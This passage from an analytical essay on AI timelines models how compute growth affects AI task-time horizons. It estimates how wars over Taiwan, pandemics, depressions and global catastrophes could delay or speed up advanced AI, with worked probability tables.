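Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is compute for experiments. F turns effective training compute into a time horizon, while λ and β play the same roles as in Ord's equation. In the model, algorithms improve only through experiments, so software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion.

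In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow at rate g, the time horizon grows at a rate of

ε(1 + λ/β)g

where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1 per cent more training compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate ε at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

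Whitfill and colleagues checked this relationship on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which come in several sizes trained by similar methods. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within each model family and test, and 95 per cent after they adjusted for uneven amounts of training data. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. They do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families.

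The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. It compares the result with a continuation of the earlier trend.

| Length of task and success rate | Delay |
|---|---|
| One week, 50 per cent | 2 years |
| One month, 50 per cent | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month, 80 per cent | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to be made after the slowdown begins. Allowing for the levelling-off at large scale lengthens the first delay from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Halving the growth rate of compute then cuts the horizon's growth rate by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

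The calendar dates are already outdated because they assume a horizon that doubles every seven months, whereas Anthropic's June 2026 essay puts the doubling time at roughly four. If the horizon's growth were proportional to growth in compute, the growth rate of compute would have had to rise by 75 per cent to explain the change, but Epoch's figures for chip sales show growth slowing. Something else must be speeding up the horizon's growth, perhaps better training methods or AI's own work on research, so the model probably overstates the delay. The model also describes a company that keeps buying more chips, but more slowly, which is much milder than an investment crash.

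### Forecasts of wars and other shocks

Few forecasters have quantified how a war or depression would affect AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) did so in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, where they multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions for AI that can do nearly all valuable work cheaply. They gave a 70 per cent chance that wars would not derail progress before 2043, 90 per cent for pandemics and 95 per cent for severe depressions, which makes the chance that none of the three would derail it about 60 per cent. The war they mainly had in mind was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, after which they expected sanctions to shut down most of the world's production of AI chips.

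Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's final figure of under 1 per cent also depends on technical estimates that look too pessimistic after three years of rapid progress. Their estimates for shocks can be considered separately, but they apply to worlds where the technology is nearly ready. They think war, regulation and engineered pandemics are all more likely in those worlds, because governments would have more to fight over and dangerous biological tools would be better.

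They treat each shock as either stopping AI before 2043 or not, and leave out the possibility that one would speed it up. A reader who discussed the essay with them guessed there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make such AI more likely by 2043, with a higher chance if the war started by about 2030 and a chance close to zero if it started in 2041. That is one person's quick guess, but it seems sensible that a military research programme would need time to make up for the lost chips.

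*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan could easily start before either government takes AGI seriously, and that most AI forecasters instead assume the war would largely be about AI. If war came that early, the chip supply would fail and no government would have a strong reason to concentrate the remaining chips on AI research, so a delay would be more likely.

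The AI 2027 team, which wrote a scenario of rapid AI progress, has run role-playing exercises that begin with AI close to automating AI research. Most end with superintelligence. Some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. Because the exercises start so late in AI development, they provide little evidence about the effects of an earlier war.

### The probability of a global catastrophe

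In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of all people within five years. The table gives the median probabilities of events before 2100.

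| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The probabilities in the first row equal about 0.12 per cent a year for superforecasters and 0.29 per cent for experts if spread evenly over the years to 2100. Most AI catastrophes could happen only once AI was very capable, so they would not delay its arrival. Excluding them leaves roughly 0.1 per cent a year for both groups, although subtracting medians gives only an approximation.

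A catastrophe that kills 10 per cent of the world's people does not necessarily cause societal collapse, as the Black Death showed. And a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply while killing far fewer people. The tournament's figures are therefore only a rough guide to the risk of a shock that would delay AI.

Other published probabilities are less useful here. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe on current trends. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives 2030 as the end of the forecast period. The study considered only harm from AI, and a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The researchers also warn against combining the 24 probabilities, because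 the risks overlap.

Small changes in wording can also greatly affect these estimates. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people gave a median 5 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage, but about a one in 15 million chance when asked for odds in the form "one in X".

### Adding the risk of collapse to a forecast

Simple arithmetic can put the risk of collapse back into a forecast that leaves it out. The calculations here are illustrative and do not come from any forecaster. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of advanced AI within T years if nothing goes wrong, and a yearly chance h of a collapse that would prevent it over that period. If the two are independent, the chance of AI falls to

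0.5 × (1 − h)^T

| Years until a 50 per cent chance | Collapse risk 0.2% a year | Collapse risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.8% | 49% |
| 16 | 48% | 43% |
| 72 | 43% | 24% |

The second row corresponds to the AI Impacts date of 2042, and the third to its date of 2098 for all occupations. The risk of collapse hardly changes a forecast of AI within two years, but it can halve the probability of AI by a date late in the century.

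The formula slightly exaggerates the effect because it includes collapses that come after AI has arrived. If AI had the same chance of arriving each year until it did, the 16-year figures would be 49 and 47 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures for wars, pandemics and depressions imply a much higher risk, about 2.5 per cent a year, which would lower the 16-year figure to 33 per cent in the simple formula.

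If a crisis could speed up AI, the overall chance of AI is the chance that it arrives with a crisis plus the chance that it arrives without one. If the risk of a crisis is 1 per cent a year, there is about a 15 per cent chance of one within 16 years. If a crisis raised the chance of AI by the end of that period from 50 to 75 per cent, the overall chance would be 54 per cent. Even if a crisis made AI certain, the overall chance would be only 57 per cent. If the risk of a crisis is 0.2 per cent a year, these overall chances would be 51 and 52 per cent.

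A crisis could also either raise or lower the probability of AI. Suppose, borrowing the guess about Taiwan, that it has a 20 per cent chance of raising the probability to 75 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of lowering it to 25 per cent. At a crisis risk of 1 per cent a year, the overall chance of AI within 16 years would be about 48 per cent.

These results would change if crises were more likely in worlds where AI was close, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect. In the extreme case, crises would strike only worlds that would otherwise have had advanced AI in time. If every crisis prevented AI, a 15 per cent chance of crisis would then lower the chance of AI from 50 to 35 per cent, rather than to 43 per cent.
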